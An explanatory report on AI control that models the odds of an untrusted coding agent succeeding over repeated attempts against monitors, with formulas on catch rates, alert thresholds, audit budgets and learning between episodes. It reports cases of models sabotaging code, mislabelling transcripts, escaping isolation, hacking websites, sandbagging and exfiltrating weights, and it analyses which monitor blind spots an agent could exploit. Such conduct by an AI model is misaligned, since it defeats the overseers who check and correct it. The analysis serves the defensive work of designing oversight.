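# Untrusted AI Agents That Get Many Attempts Against Their Monitors

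## The setting: an agent, its monitors and many episodes

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task step by step, using an AI model to read files, run commands, look at the results and choose the next action. Companies now run such agents thousands of times a day, often with nobody watching. An *untrusted agent* is one whose operators do not assume that it shares their aims. They may well think it does, but they don't want the company's safety to depend on that belief, so they put checks around the agent. No check catches everything, and the number of runs matters because an agent that fails to get past the checks once can try again on another task, perhaps a minute later. How likely it is to succeed before somebody stops it is a question for AI safety, though much of the mathematics comes from older work on machine failures, audits, arms inspections and the deterrence of crime.

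### A coding agent at work

At a hypothetical software company, engineers give a coding agent 2,000 tasks on a typical working day, such as fixing a bug, updating a library or finding out why the nightly tests fail. An *episode* is one run of the agent on one task, from the first input to the last action. Over 250 such days, the company runs half a million episodes.

Companies already work this way. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), its model Claude Opus 4.6 was in wide use inside the company by early 2026 for research, model training and security, both with and without a human operator. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of how rarely a person steps in when OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an environment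 that limits what the agent's commands can access. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, the coding agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

An *attempt* is an episode in which the agent tries to do something its operators would forbid. In the invented company, the agent might fix the bug it was given and also hide a weakness in the billing software. This report counts whole episodes because single actions can be misleading. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked for very long stretches and could take steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved. The model's persistence also gave it more chances to do something unwanted. One long episode may therefore include many tries,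 so counting it as a single attempt is a simplification.

A *monitor* is an automatic check that scores an episode for suspicion and flags it if the score is high enough. An *audit* is a closer and costlier examination of an episode, by people or by a stronger system. Four figures describe how well the two cover the agent's work:

| Term | Meaning | In the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of episodes that the monitor sees at all | 95% |
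| Miss rate, or false-negative rate | Share of attempts that the monitor fails to flag, among the episodes it sees | 20% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless episodes that the monitor flags, again among those it sees | 1% |
| Audit budget | Number of audits that the company can do in a period | 10 a day |

The monitor reviews 1,900 of the day's 2,000 episodes. Nearly all of them are harmless, and wrongly flagging 1% of those produces about 19 false alarms, while the staff can audit only ten episodes. An attempt has a 95% chance of occurring in an episode the monitor reviews and then an 80% chance of being flagged, so its overall chance of being flagged is 76%.

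That 76% depends on attempts being no more common in the unseen episodes than in the rest. If they all fell in the uncovered 5%, even a perfect monitor would flag none of them. Such gaps can also go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic had one for eleven months in a classifier that guards against help with chemical and biological weapons, as the security blog ai.rud.is noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company has since widened its coverage of agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August 2026, reports that monitoring after the fact now extends to "most other forms" of internal work by its frontier agents, though not all.

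The miss rate is also harder to know than the false-positive rate. A company can estimate false positives from everyday work by auditing flags and counting the false alarms. Missed attempts raise no flags, so operators have to test the monitor on episodes they already know contain an attempt, such as recorded incidents and simulated attacks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) includes both among its tests. A measured miss rate of 20% therefore applies only to the attempts that the testers chose to include.

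### Why developers plan for this case

AI control is the practice of limiting the harm a model could do, without assuming that the model is aligned (that its aims match those of the people it works for). Alignment research tries to make attempts to cause harm rare, whereas control tries to ensure that they fail or that somebody catches them, even if the model is working against its overseers.

Most developers who plan for this setting do not believe they are in it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the models the company had deployed as of that summer to be very low but not completely negligible. They were moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not consider this sufficient on its own, so they also examined each of the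 main ways harm could occur. In February 2026 Anthropic again rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". By August, as ai.rud.is pointed out, it had raised its rating to "low" for what it now called misalignment in high-stakes settings.

Anthropic considers serious harm very unlikely if a model cannot reliably do complex technical work and humans review everything it produces. If models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, the company considers serious harm "highly plausible", and the likelihood then depends on the models' goals and on the monitoring. Anthropic names three possible causes: a model that persistently pursues dangerous goals, one that pursues them only in some situations, and one that makes a more innocent mistake when the stakes happen to be high.

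Some evidence suggests that the case is worth planning for. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report simulations in which frontier models, acting as agents, covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to shape what happened downstream. Because the situations were staged, they show that models can behave this way but provide little evidence of how often they would at work. OpenAI also acknowledges, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, that models being tested with reduced safeguards broke out of their isolation and compromised real systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

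Developers also cannot rely on measuring alignment alone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains where fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits each fall short. Developers face regulatory pressure too. OpenAI published a governance framework in May 2026 that ties the company's safety practices to Californian and European rules and includes loss of control among the risks.

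### Three results of an attempt

Suppose the agent in the invented company does try to hide a weakness in the billing software.

It may succeed without anyone catching it. The chance of this is the *undetected success rate*, *s*.

The company catches an attempt with probability *c*, the *catch rate*. An attempt counts as caught only if the company detects it, recognises it as deliberate and acts on it. It doesn't count if the monitor flags the episode but a reviewer mistakes the deliberate weakness for clumsy coding.

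The attempt may also fail without anyone noticing. For example, the tests might reject the change, or another engineer might rewrite the file the next morning for unrelated reasons. The probability of this outcome is 1 − *s* − *c*.

People tend to forget that an attempt can fail without the company noticing it. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, the company catches 30, another 10 succeed undetected and 60 fail unnoticed. Then *c* is 30% and *s* is 10%. If a monitor flags 76% of attempts, that rate affects the outcomes but is neither *c* nor *s*. The 60 unnoticed failures do no damage, but the company learns nothing from them and the agent can keep trying.

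OpenAI has published a real example. The company replayed situations in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards, and the safeguards missed some low-severity cases. In one, the agent issued a command to kill every process it could reach on its machine, but the command had no effect because it timed out.

Some monitors review an episode only after it ends, so a company can catch an attempt that has already worked. For example, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI's system for its internal coding agents reviews sessions after they end and passes suspicious ones to people. If the company catches a successful attempt, the episode still counts under *c*, because *s* covers only successes that nobody catches, but the value of catching it depends on whether the company can still undo the harm.

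### The layers of protection in 2026

Developers say they use several layers of protection because if one fails, another may still work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists four: model alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a similar set of layers, with monitoring after the fact, sandboxing, review of code changes, and blocking classifiers.

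Alignment training, if it works, reduces the number of attempts. A sandbox lowers *s* by making attempts fail that would otherwise succeed, but it doesn't raise *c* unless someone finds out that the agent was trying to get past it. With a strong sandbox and no monitor, an agent could keep trying for as long as the company ran it. A blocking safeguard stops the action immediately, and can also raise *c* if it alerts someone. Monitoring after the fact comes too late to prevent the action, so its value depends on what people do next.

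OpenAI monitors its models in layers, from automatic checks on a model's internal activity, through AI reviewers and investigators, to a response by people. After it paused a long-running model because of its behaviour in internal use, OpenAI added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it, and gave users a better view of what the agent was doing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

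### One success or many

Some harms require only one success. In the invented company, for example, an agent needs to send the customer database to an outside server only once. Of the ways a model could cause harm that Anthropic examined in February, the clearest example is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it up) to computers outside the developer's control.

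Other harms need many successes. Anthropic's list also includes "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research, in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across a great many tasks. A thousand weak experiments might set a field back, even though any one of them would change nothing.

Repetition favours the agent when a harm takes only one success. When a harm takes many, the agent has to keep succeeding without being caught. Suppose that the first catch ends the series, and that the agent is always as likely to get its next success as to be caught first. It then has a one in two chance of completing a harm that takes one success. For a harm that takes ten, its chance is about one in a thousand, the same as winning ten coin flips in a row.

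That comparison makes the overseer's position look better than it is, though, because small harms are harder to recognise. Deliberately weak work looks like ordinary weak work, and an engineer who comes across it will probably fix it and move on. The series of attempts continues because nobody has recognised the work as an attempt. A harm that needs a thousand successes may be the less risky choice for the agent if hardly anyone would recognise even one of them as an attempt.

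Threats also differ in whether people can undo the harm. A hidden weakness in the billing software takes one success to plant, but the company can remove it if somebody finds it before anyone uses it. Once the database has left the company's systems, the company cannot get it back. Catching the agent on its fifth attempt may still let people undo the harm from the first four if the threat is reversible, but if it is irreversible, they have to catch the agent before its first success. In its August report, Anthropic makes separate claims for reversible threats, irreversible threats and diffuse sandbagging, and holds in each case that it is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm.

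### What repetition changes

If the agent made an attempt in one episode out of 10,000, an engineer who gave it ten tasks every working day would encounter an attempt about once in four years and could reasonably call the agent reliable. The company would face about 50 a year. How fast the chance of a success grows over those 50 attempts depends on *s*, and also on *c*, because a catch may end the series early.

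Catching the agent may end its series of attempts, depending on how the company responds. If the company only closes the offending session, the same model keeps working on the day's other 1,999 tasks. Withdrawing the agent altogether, as OpenAI did with its long-running model until it had rebuilt the safeguards, ends the series at least until access returns.

The effect of repeated attempts also depends on whether the attempts are alike. A monitor with a 20% miss rate might have a one-in-five chance of missing any attempt, or it might always flag four kinds of attempt and never the fifth. The two would score the same on a test with equal numbers of each kind. But the first monitor will soon flag an agent that keeps trying, while the second will never flag an agent that happens to keep to the fifth kind, whether it makes 50 attempts or 5,000. The difference between Anthropic's three causes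 matters here, because a model making an innocent mistake would not be looking for the fifth kind, while a model with a persistent goal might be.

Many agents start each task with no memory of earlier ones beyond what remains in files, notes or the code itself. Such an agent cannot easily learn from its failures in earlier episodes, and may repeat one that it has no record of. It can still learn within a single long episode. OpenAI concluded that a model that works well over long stretches can discover what an approval system fails to catch. The company running the agent has an advantage if it keeps its logs, because it can review half a million old episodes with a monitor that did not exist when the agent ran them.

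## The odds when attempts repeat

The odds over the invented company's 50 or so attempts a year are easiest to work out for two extreme responses to a catch: either the agent carries on as before, or the first catch ends the series for good. Real companies fall somewhere in between. Both calculations are short if every attempt has the same *s* and *c* and no attempt affects the odds of the next. These assumptions are not very realistic, but starting with the simple case makes the effects of varied targets and of learning much easier to see.

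### When a catch changes nothing

A single attempt has a chance of 1 − *s* of not succeeding undetected. For two attempts in a row the chance is (1 − *s*) × (1 − *s*), and for *N* attempts it is (1 − *s*)^*N*. The chance of at least one undetected success is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*

If *s* is 0.001, one attempt in a thousand succeeds undetected on average, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 63%. The chance is below 100% because some series of 1,000 attempts contain more than one success and others contain none. For a short series, multiplying *N* by *s* gives a close approximation. For 50 attempts it gives 5%, while the exact chance is about 4.9%. The chance passes 50% at the 693rd attempt and 99% at about the 4,600th.

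A company can also start from the risk it will accept and calculate the *s* it needs. To keep the chance of at least one success below 1% over 1,000 attempts, it needs an *s* of about one in 100,000.

### When the first catch ends the series

Now suppose *c* is 0.01 and the company withdraws the agent the first time it is caught. The value of *c* depends on the monitor, the audits and the people who read the results.

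The agent succeeds on its first attempt with probability *s*. For its first success to come on the second attempt, the first attempt has to fail unnoticed, which has probability 1 − *s* − *c*, and then the second has to succeed. That gives (1 − *s* − *c*) × *s*. For the third attempt it is (1 − *s* − *c*)² × *s*, and so on. Adding up the chances for all *N* attempts gives

*s*/(*s* + *c*) × [1 − (1 − *s* − *c*)^*N*]

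The term in square brackets is the chance that the series has produced a success or a catch by attempt *N*. The fraction in front is the chance that the success came first. With *s* at 0.001 and *c* at 0.01, the fraction is 1/11, or about 9%. After 1,000 attempts, the bracketed term is so close to 1 that it barely changes the result.

| Attempts | Chance of a success if catches change nothing | Chance of a success if the first catch ends the series |
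|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.1% |

A thousand attempts therefore carry a 63% risk under one policy and a 9% risk under the other, with the same agent and the same monitor. The strict policy hardly helps over the 50 attempts of the company's first year, because there is a 58% chance that the agent will neither succeed nor give itself away in that time. A series lasts 1/(*s* + *c*) attempts on average, here about 91, and the policy only starts to reduce the risk substantially around then. If the company is slow to react, the attempts the agent makes in the meantime add to the risk.

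The dice game craps works the same way. A player whose first roll is a four keeps rolling until they either roll another four and win or roll a seven and lose. Of the 36 ways two dice can land, three make four and six make seven, so the player wins one time in three. Other rolls only prolong the game, just as unnoticed failures delay the result without changing the agent's chance of winning.

In the long run, the risk depends on the ratio of *s* to *c*, so it can still be high when *s* is small. Suppose an agent succeeds undetected once in 10,000 attempts, and the company catches it just as rarely. That agent has an even chance of succeeding before the company catches it. An agent that succeeds undetected once in 100 attempts, but is caught half the time, has only about a 2% chance. The first agent's series lasts 5,000 attempts on average, which would take a century at 50 attempts a year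 or five days at 1,000 a day.

Either halving *s* or doubling *c* lowers the eventual risk in the running example from 9.1% to 4.8%, but halving *s* helps more over a short period. Across the first 50 attempts, halving *s* cuts the risk from 3.9% to 2.0%, while doubling *c* cuts it only to 3.1%, because a catch only prevents later attempts. A restriction that turned half of all successes and half of all catches into unnoticed failures would double the length of the series but leave the eventual risk at 9.1%.

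When the harm is irreversible, attempts that are caught only after they have worked also count as successes. If one catch in ten comes that late, the chance that the harm happens at all is 0.002/0.011, or about 18%, twice the chance of undetected success.

The order of events also matters for an argument in Anthropic's August report. It holds that a model causing reversible harm through its work inside the company would probably have to try many times. Many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, so the company would probably detect at least one and could then limit the harm. With *c* at 0.01, the chance of at least one catch in 1,000 attempts is over 99.99%. But if nobody acts until all 1,000 attempts are over, the chance of at least one undetected success is 63%. Anthropic applies the argument only to reversible threats, where a late catch can still be very useful.

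The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that detection is as likely as this suggests, partly because dangerous misalignment might look the same as the milder kinds that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. If so, the monitor would flag attempts that nobody recognised, and *c* would be much lower than the flag rate. thezvi also points to an evaluation in which a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only during a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. The figure shows that a very large number of episodes can pass without anyone noticing a problem with the setup, although most of those runs involved no attack and so weren't missed attempts. If *c* is close to zero, repeated attempts don't help the overseer.

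### Harms that take many successes

For a harm like diffuse sandbagging, the useful number is how many successes the agent can expect before the first catch. Unnoticed failures drop out again. Among the attempts that end in either a success or a catch, each is a success with probability *s*/(*s* + *c*), so the chance of at least *m* successes before the first catch is that fraction raised to the power *m*. Adding these chances for *m* = 1, 2, 3 and onwards gives the mean number of successes before the first catch:

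*s*/*c*

In the running example, the mean number of successes is 0.1, and an agent that needed ten would have about a one in 26 billion chance of getting them.

The agent's odds are much better when it produces deliberately weak research. Suppose that half of its weak results do their damage unnoticed and that the company recognises only one in 2,000 as deliberate. Then *s* is 0.5, *c* is 0.0005, and the agent can expect 1,000 successes before the first catch. A few very long series raise that average, so the agent's chance of reaching 1,000 is about 37%. That is still four times the 9% chance of a single success in the running example.

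The same arithmetic applies to bank robbers. *The Return on the Average Bank Robbery Is "Rubbish"*, in Scientific American, describes a study by the economists Barry Reilly, Neil Rickman and Robert Witt of confidential records of 364 raids on British banks between 2005 and 2008. Gill (2012), in *Banks*, puts a robber's chance of staying free after each raid at 0.8, which makes the chance of staying free after three raids 0.512. After four raids, the robber is more likely than not to be in prison. With a 0.2 chance of being caught each time, a robber completes four raids on average before the one that leads to capture. At the average return of about £12,700 per person per raid, those four bring in about £51,000, or roughly two years of the average full-time wage at the time.

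### Easy and hard targets

So far every attempt has had the same chance. In a real company, a weakness hidden in a file that nobody reads has better prospects than one in payment code that several engineers review. If the attempts have success rates *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ, and catches change nothing, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) … (1 − *s*ₙ)

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this expression for the combined risk from many queries to a language model, each with a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries most likely to produce one.

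Differences in the chance of success between attempts barely affect the overall odds if the agent meets the whole range of targets. If 100 of 1,000 attempts each have a 1% chance of success and the other 900 have none, the average chance is 0.1% and the chance of at least one success is 63.4%. If every attempt had a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 63.2%.

The mix of targets matters a lot if the agent keeps returning to the same one. Suppose the agent picks a target at random from this mixture and spends all 1,000 attempts on it. Its chance of success is then about 10%, because nine times out of ten it has picked a target where nothing works. Each failure also makes it more likely that the target is one of these. After 100 failures, the chance that the agent has picked one of the easier targets has dropped from 10% to about 4%, and the chance that its next attempt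 succeeds from 0.1% to 0.04%.

Real targets come in more than two grades, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what happens when success rates vary continuously. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem at each try, its chance of failing *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially, since every extra attempt cuts it by the same factor. Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain why earlier researchers had found a much slower decline, a power law, when they averaged over a whole set of problems. Under a power law, each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the average failure rate by the same factor.

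Both patterns hold. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the failure rate on individual items falls exponentially, using records of small language models solving 128 mathematics problems and of leading AI systems facing 159 prompts they were supposed to refuse. The average falls more slowly because some items have a tiny *p*, the chance of success per attempt. After *k* attempts, the model has solved nearly all the problems whose *p* is well above 1/*k* and hardly any of those whose *p* is well below it. The average failure rate is therefore roughly the share of problems with *p* below 1/*k*, and how fast that share shrinks depends on how many very hard problems the set contains.

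Their theorem makes this exact. Let *b* and *C* be positive constants. If the density of success rates close to zero behaves like

*C* × *p*^(*b* − 1)

then, for large *k*,

−log(average chance of success within *k* attempts) ≈ *C* × Γ(*b*) × *k*^(−*b*)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, and it contributes only a constant here. When success is nearly certain, the left-hand side is almost equal to the average chance of failure. So if success rates have a power-law tail near zero, the average failure rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts. Under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law only if the success rates have such a tail.

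Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes *b* equal to 1. The average failure rate after *k* attempts is then 1/(*k* + 1), so after 1,000 attempts about one target in 1,000 remains unbroken. If *b* is 0.3, there are many more very hard targets, and the number of attempts has to grow about tenfold to halve the number of unbroken targets.

The power law doesn't always hold. Attacks on one model in the data, Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned, succeeded on every prompt within the number of tries allowed. The model had no tail of very hard prompts, and the attacks' average success rate rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that such tails are common in benchmarks partly because people design benchmarks to contain a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers find power laws interesting and write about them. Companies don't design billing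 software with that goal, so an overseer would have to check whether its weak points follow the same pattern.

The slow rise in the average success rate protects only targets that the agent must get past one at a time. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) derived the same power law and compared two ways to use a fixed number of attempts on a large pool of problems. A model that stays with each problem until it is solved gets stuck on the hard ones. If the exponent is 0.5, 100 times as many attempts yield only ten times as many solutions. If the model instead moves to a new problem after every failure, it solves problems at a steady rate equal to the average single-attempt success rate across the pool. They proved that this policy is the best one whatever the spread of difficulty.

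Ordinary work already comes close to that policy, because a company gives its agent a different task in each episode. An agent that made an attempt wherever it was working would spread its attempts over many targets without planning to. If the agent could cause the harm through any of several hundred files, an overseer should use the average *s*. The slower power law applies when the agent needs one particular thing, such as the customer database, and has to keep attacking the same well-guarded target.

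If catches end the series and each attempt falls on a fresh target at random, the formula for a series with catches still works with the average *s* and the average *c*, as long as both are averaged before taking the ratio. Suppose that on nine targets in ten, no attempt succeeds and the company catches 1.1% of attempts, while on the tenth, 1% of attempts succeed and the company catches none. An agent that meets the targets at random has about a 9% chance of succeeding before the first catch, as before. An agent that happens to keep attempting targets like the tenth is almost certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts.

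The rare targets with high success rates therefore matter most, and a small test is likely to miss them. To forecast them, Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of a harmful answer for each query in a small set, took the ten highest values, and extended the trend to much larger sets. Using between 100 and 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones, and came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. An error within a factor of ten could still be the difference between a 9% risk and a 50% risk, but the forecasts are better than assuming that an outcome absent from 1,000 tests won't occur in 90,000.

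*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a related test on 7,725 queries, made from 309 questions with 25 wordings each. Estimates from 30% of the queries gave a reliable picture of the worst cases in the other 70%. But with a random split, nearly every question has wordings on both sides, so the unseen queries were not very new. The queries in Jones and colleagues' main tests likewise came from the same source as the ones they forecast, and the simulated users did not adapt to the answers. An agent that looked for weak points would be harder to forecast.

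### When attempts build on earlier ones

People who fail repeatedly usually try to do better next time, which would make *s* rise along the series. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, examined how often this works, using three very large collections of records:

| Field | Records | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 776,721 applications for a standard research grant from the US National Institutes of Health, by 139,091 investigators, 1985–2015 | The application received funding |
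| Startups | 58,111 companies involving 253,579 people, 1970–2016 | A stock-market listing or a high-value sale or merger |
| Security | 170,350 attacks by 3,178 terrorist organisations, 1970–2017 | The attack killed at least one person |

In all three fields, the last failure before a success was better than the first, though the evidence for startups was weaker. Long runs of failure were also more common than chance alone would produce. Neither chance nor steady learning explains both findings. If only chance were at work, attempts would not improve with practice, and long runs of failure would be exponentially rare, as in the formulas above. Steady learning from failure would explain the improvement, but it would make the runs shorter than chance predicts.

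To explain this, Yin and colleagues built a model in which each attempt has many parts, like the budget and the data plan in a grant application. For each part, a person either makes a new version, whose quality is random, or reuses the best version from the last *k* attempts. The better that version is, the less likely the person is to replace it. If it scores *x* on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance of making a new one is (1 − *x*)^α, where α is a positive number that describes how the person responds to quality.

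With *k* = 0 the person remembers nothing, and the model reduces to pure chance. One might expect gradual improvement as *k* grows, but the model has a threshold at

*k** = 1/α

Below the threshold, people lose good versions before they can build on them, and their attempts stop getting better after a little early progress. Above it, they keep improving, but once *k* is more than one above the threshold, remembering more attempts doesn't make them improve faster. When α is 0.6, for instance, the threshold is about 1.7, so people keep improving only if they draw on at least their last two attempts.

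The records match several of the model's predictions. Those who eventually succeeded and those who never did performed equally well at first and failed about the same number of times. But those who eventually succeeded began trying again at shorter and shorter intervals, and the two groups were already distinguishable by the second failure. Using only the timing of the first three failures, Yin and colleagues could predict which investigators would eventually get a grant with a score close to 0.7, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

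An agent that starts every episode afresh has *k* = 0. It has no earlier version to reuse, so *s* does not change and the formulas for identical or varied attempts apply unchanged. Some evidence suggests that this describes present agents fairly well. Anthropic examined cybersecurity incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during evaluations. Each incident involved a single instance of Claude, and none of these instances tried to coordinate with other agents. But the models were trying to solve the exercises they had been given, so they had little reason to leave anything for a later episode.

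The threshold is a reason to be careful about small amounts of memory. Notes and code kept between episodes could take an agent from *k* = 0 to *k* = 2 or more. The model gives no value of α for an AI agent, so we can't use it to work out where the threshold would be.

Remembering earlier attempts also doesn't help without some idea of what went wrong. In the model, people know how good each part of an earlier attempt was. Grant applicants often get scores and comments, but an agent may learn nothing when an unrelated rewrite removes its change.

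There are other reasons not to carry the result over directly. The model leaves out forgetting and learning from other people's failures, and many copies of the same AI could be very good at learning from each other's failures if they shared notes. The model also has no catch rate. Yin and colleagues counted a terrorist organisation as unsuccessful if at least five years had passed since its last failed attack, which could mean that it gave up or that the police broke it up.

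The catch rate strongly affects how much an agent gains from learning. In the running example, *s* is 0.001 and *c* is 0.01. If the first catch ends the series, an agent that learns enough from its first 50 attempts to raise *s* tenfold increases its eventual chance of success from 9% to about 33%. If it needs 500 attempts to learn the same amount, its chance rises only to 9.3%, because the company will almost always have caught it before it finishes learning. If catches change nothing, the slow learner's chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 99.6%, compared with 63% for an agent that learns nothing.

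## What a monitor's miss rate means when few alerts can be read

A company may catch far fewer attempts than its monitor flags, because an alert only leads to a catch if somebody reads it. A company that runs agents on a large scale can get far more alerts than its staff have time to read. It may then catch more attempts with a monitor that misses most of them than with one that misses few.

### From a score to an alert

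The operator of a monitor chooses its *threshold*, the suspicion score at which an agent's run triggers an alert. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the evaluation group METR had AI monitors score each run from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to deserve a flag. METR then set the threshold so that 5% of innocent runs would exceed it. For one pairing of agent and monitor, the threshold was 0.12. A score of 0.13 was therefore enough for an alert, even though, taken literally, it means that the run is probably fine. Whether a run triggers an alert depends on how its score compares with the scores of innocent runs.

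Lowering the threshold flags more attempts and more harmless episodes, so the miss rate falls as the false-positive rate rises. Reducing both rates requires a better monitor. The *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC curve, shows this trade-off by plotting the share of attempts flagged against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that nothing raises an alert, and ends at the top right, where everything does. Random guessing would give a straight diagonal. A good monitor's curve climbs steeply and then flattens, because some attempts look unlike anything in ordinary work and others look almost exactly like it.

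The area under this curve is a common summary of a monitor's quality, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. But the area gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, and a company with few auditors can only use the far left of the curve. METR's 5% is reasonable for comparing monitors in a small test, but at a company running a million episodes a day, it would produce 50,000 false alarms a day. If the staff could read 500 alerts a day, they would see about 1% of the attempts even if the monitor flagged every one.

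### Why nearly all alerts are false

When attempts are rare, even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a million people take the test, 99 of the 100 who have the disease test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess much higher because they overlook the *base rate*, which is how common the disease is.

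For a monitor, let *p* be the share of episodes that contain an attempt, *d* the share of attempts it flags (1 minus the miss rate) and *f* the false-positive rate. The share of alerts that are genuine is

*p* × *d* / [*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

Axelsson applied this formula to a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so that *p* is 0.00002. If the detector flags every intrusion, its false-positive rate must be as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be genuine. If it flags only 70% of intrusions at that false-positive rate, the genuine share drops to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, the genuine share falls to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Because almost all the records are harmless, a small change in the false-positive rate affects the genuine share more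 than a large change in the detection rate.

The same imbalance makes the absence of an alert look more informative than it is. If ten episodes in a million contain attempts, a company could switch its monitor off and still say truthfully that 99.999% of the episodes without an alert were harmless.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) argues that because hackers are such a small proportion of users, acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. An operator who withdrew an AI agent at every alert would get hardly any work out of it. Audits are a middle option, but the operator can run only a limited number of them.

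### A million episodes and 500 audits

Suppose a large company runs a million episodes a day, ten of them contain attempts, and its staff can audit 500. The monitor covers every episode, and the company is choosing between two thresholds for it. If the auditors can't read all the alerts, they pick which ones to read at random.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 20% | 60% |
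| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Attempts flagged per day | 8 | 4 |
| False alarms per day | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| Share of alerts that are genuine | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Share of alerts that auditors read | 5% | 99% |
| Share of attempts that auditors read | 4% | 40% |

The high threshold has three times the miss rate of the low one, but it lets the auditors read ten times as many attempts. They read about four a day on average, compared with one every two and a half days at the low threshold.

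If there are more alerts than audits, the share of attempts that auditors read is roughly

*d* × *A* / (*N* × *f*)

where *A* is the number of audits and *N* the number of episodes. With *A* and *N* fixed, the company should look at the ratio of *d* to *f*. This ratio is 80 at the low threshold and 800 at the high one. Raising the threshold only helps up to a point, however. Once there are fewer alerts than audits, auditors have time to spare and a still higher threshold just loses attempts. The best setting here produces about as many alerts as the staff can read.

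The auditors could also keep the low threshold and start with the highest scores. The top 500 of the 10,000 alerts are nearly the same episodes that the high threshold would have flagged, so they would again read about 40% of the attempts. The low threshold does its damage when a company treats all alerts as equal and reads them at random or as they arrive. (Always reading the highest scores has a weakness of its own if the agent can adapt to it.)

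These differences directly affect the agent's odds in a series that ends at the first catch. Suppose that *s* is 0.001, as before, and that the company catches every attempt its auditors read. The agent's chance of eventually succeeding undetected is then 2.4% with the low threshold and 0.25% with the high one.

Growth in the number of episodes can undo the improvement. Axelsson expected log data to grow faster than intrusions, which would lower the base rate further. With AI agents, attempts may well grow in proportion to the work, because the same model does all of it. Suppose the company doubles its episodes to two million a day, attempts double to 20, and it keeps the high threshold and its 500 audits. It now gets about 1,000 alerts and reads half of them. It still catches about four attempts a day, but that is 20% of the total, down from 40%. The agent's long-run odds of succeeding before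 a catch have roughly doubled, even though the monitor is as accurate as before.

### Five factors in the catch rate

An attempt has to pass through five stages before it counts as caught through monitoring, so the catch rate is a product:

*c* = coverage × flagging × reading × recognition × action

Each factor is a share of the attempts that got through the previous stage. Recognition, for example, is the share of attempts that auditors identify as deliberate among those they read. An employee might also find an attempt by chance, which would add a little to *c*.

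The invented software company from the start of this report gets about 19 alerts a day and can audit ten. If its auditors recognise 60% of the attempts they read, and the company acts on 90% of those, its catch rate is 21%:

| Stage | Share that gets through | Share of all attempts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 95% | 95% |
| Flagging | 80% | 76% |
| Reading | 52% | 40% |
| Recognition | 60% | 24% |
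| Action | 90% | 21% |

The product can never be larger than its smallest factor. This company leaves half its alerts unread, so it would catch only about half of all attempts even if everything else were perfect. Replacing the monitor with one that never missed an attempt would raise *c* from 21% to 27%. Auditing all the alerts, which would take nine more audits a day, would raise it to 41%. Improving any factor by a tenth improves the product by a tenth, but the smallest factor has the most room to improve.

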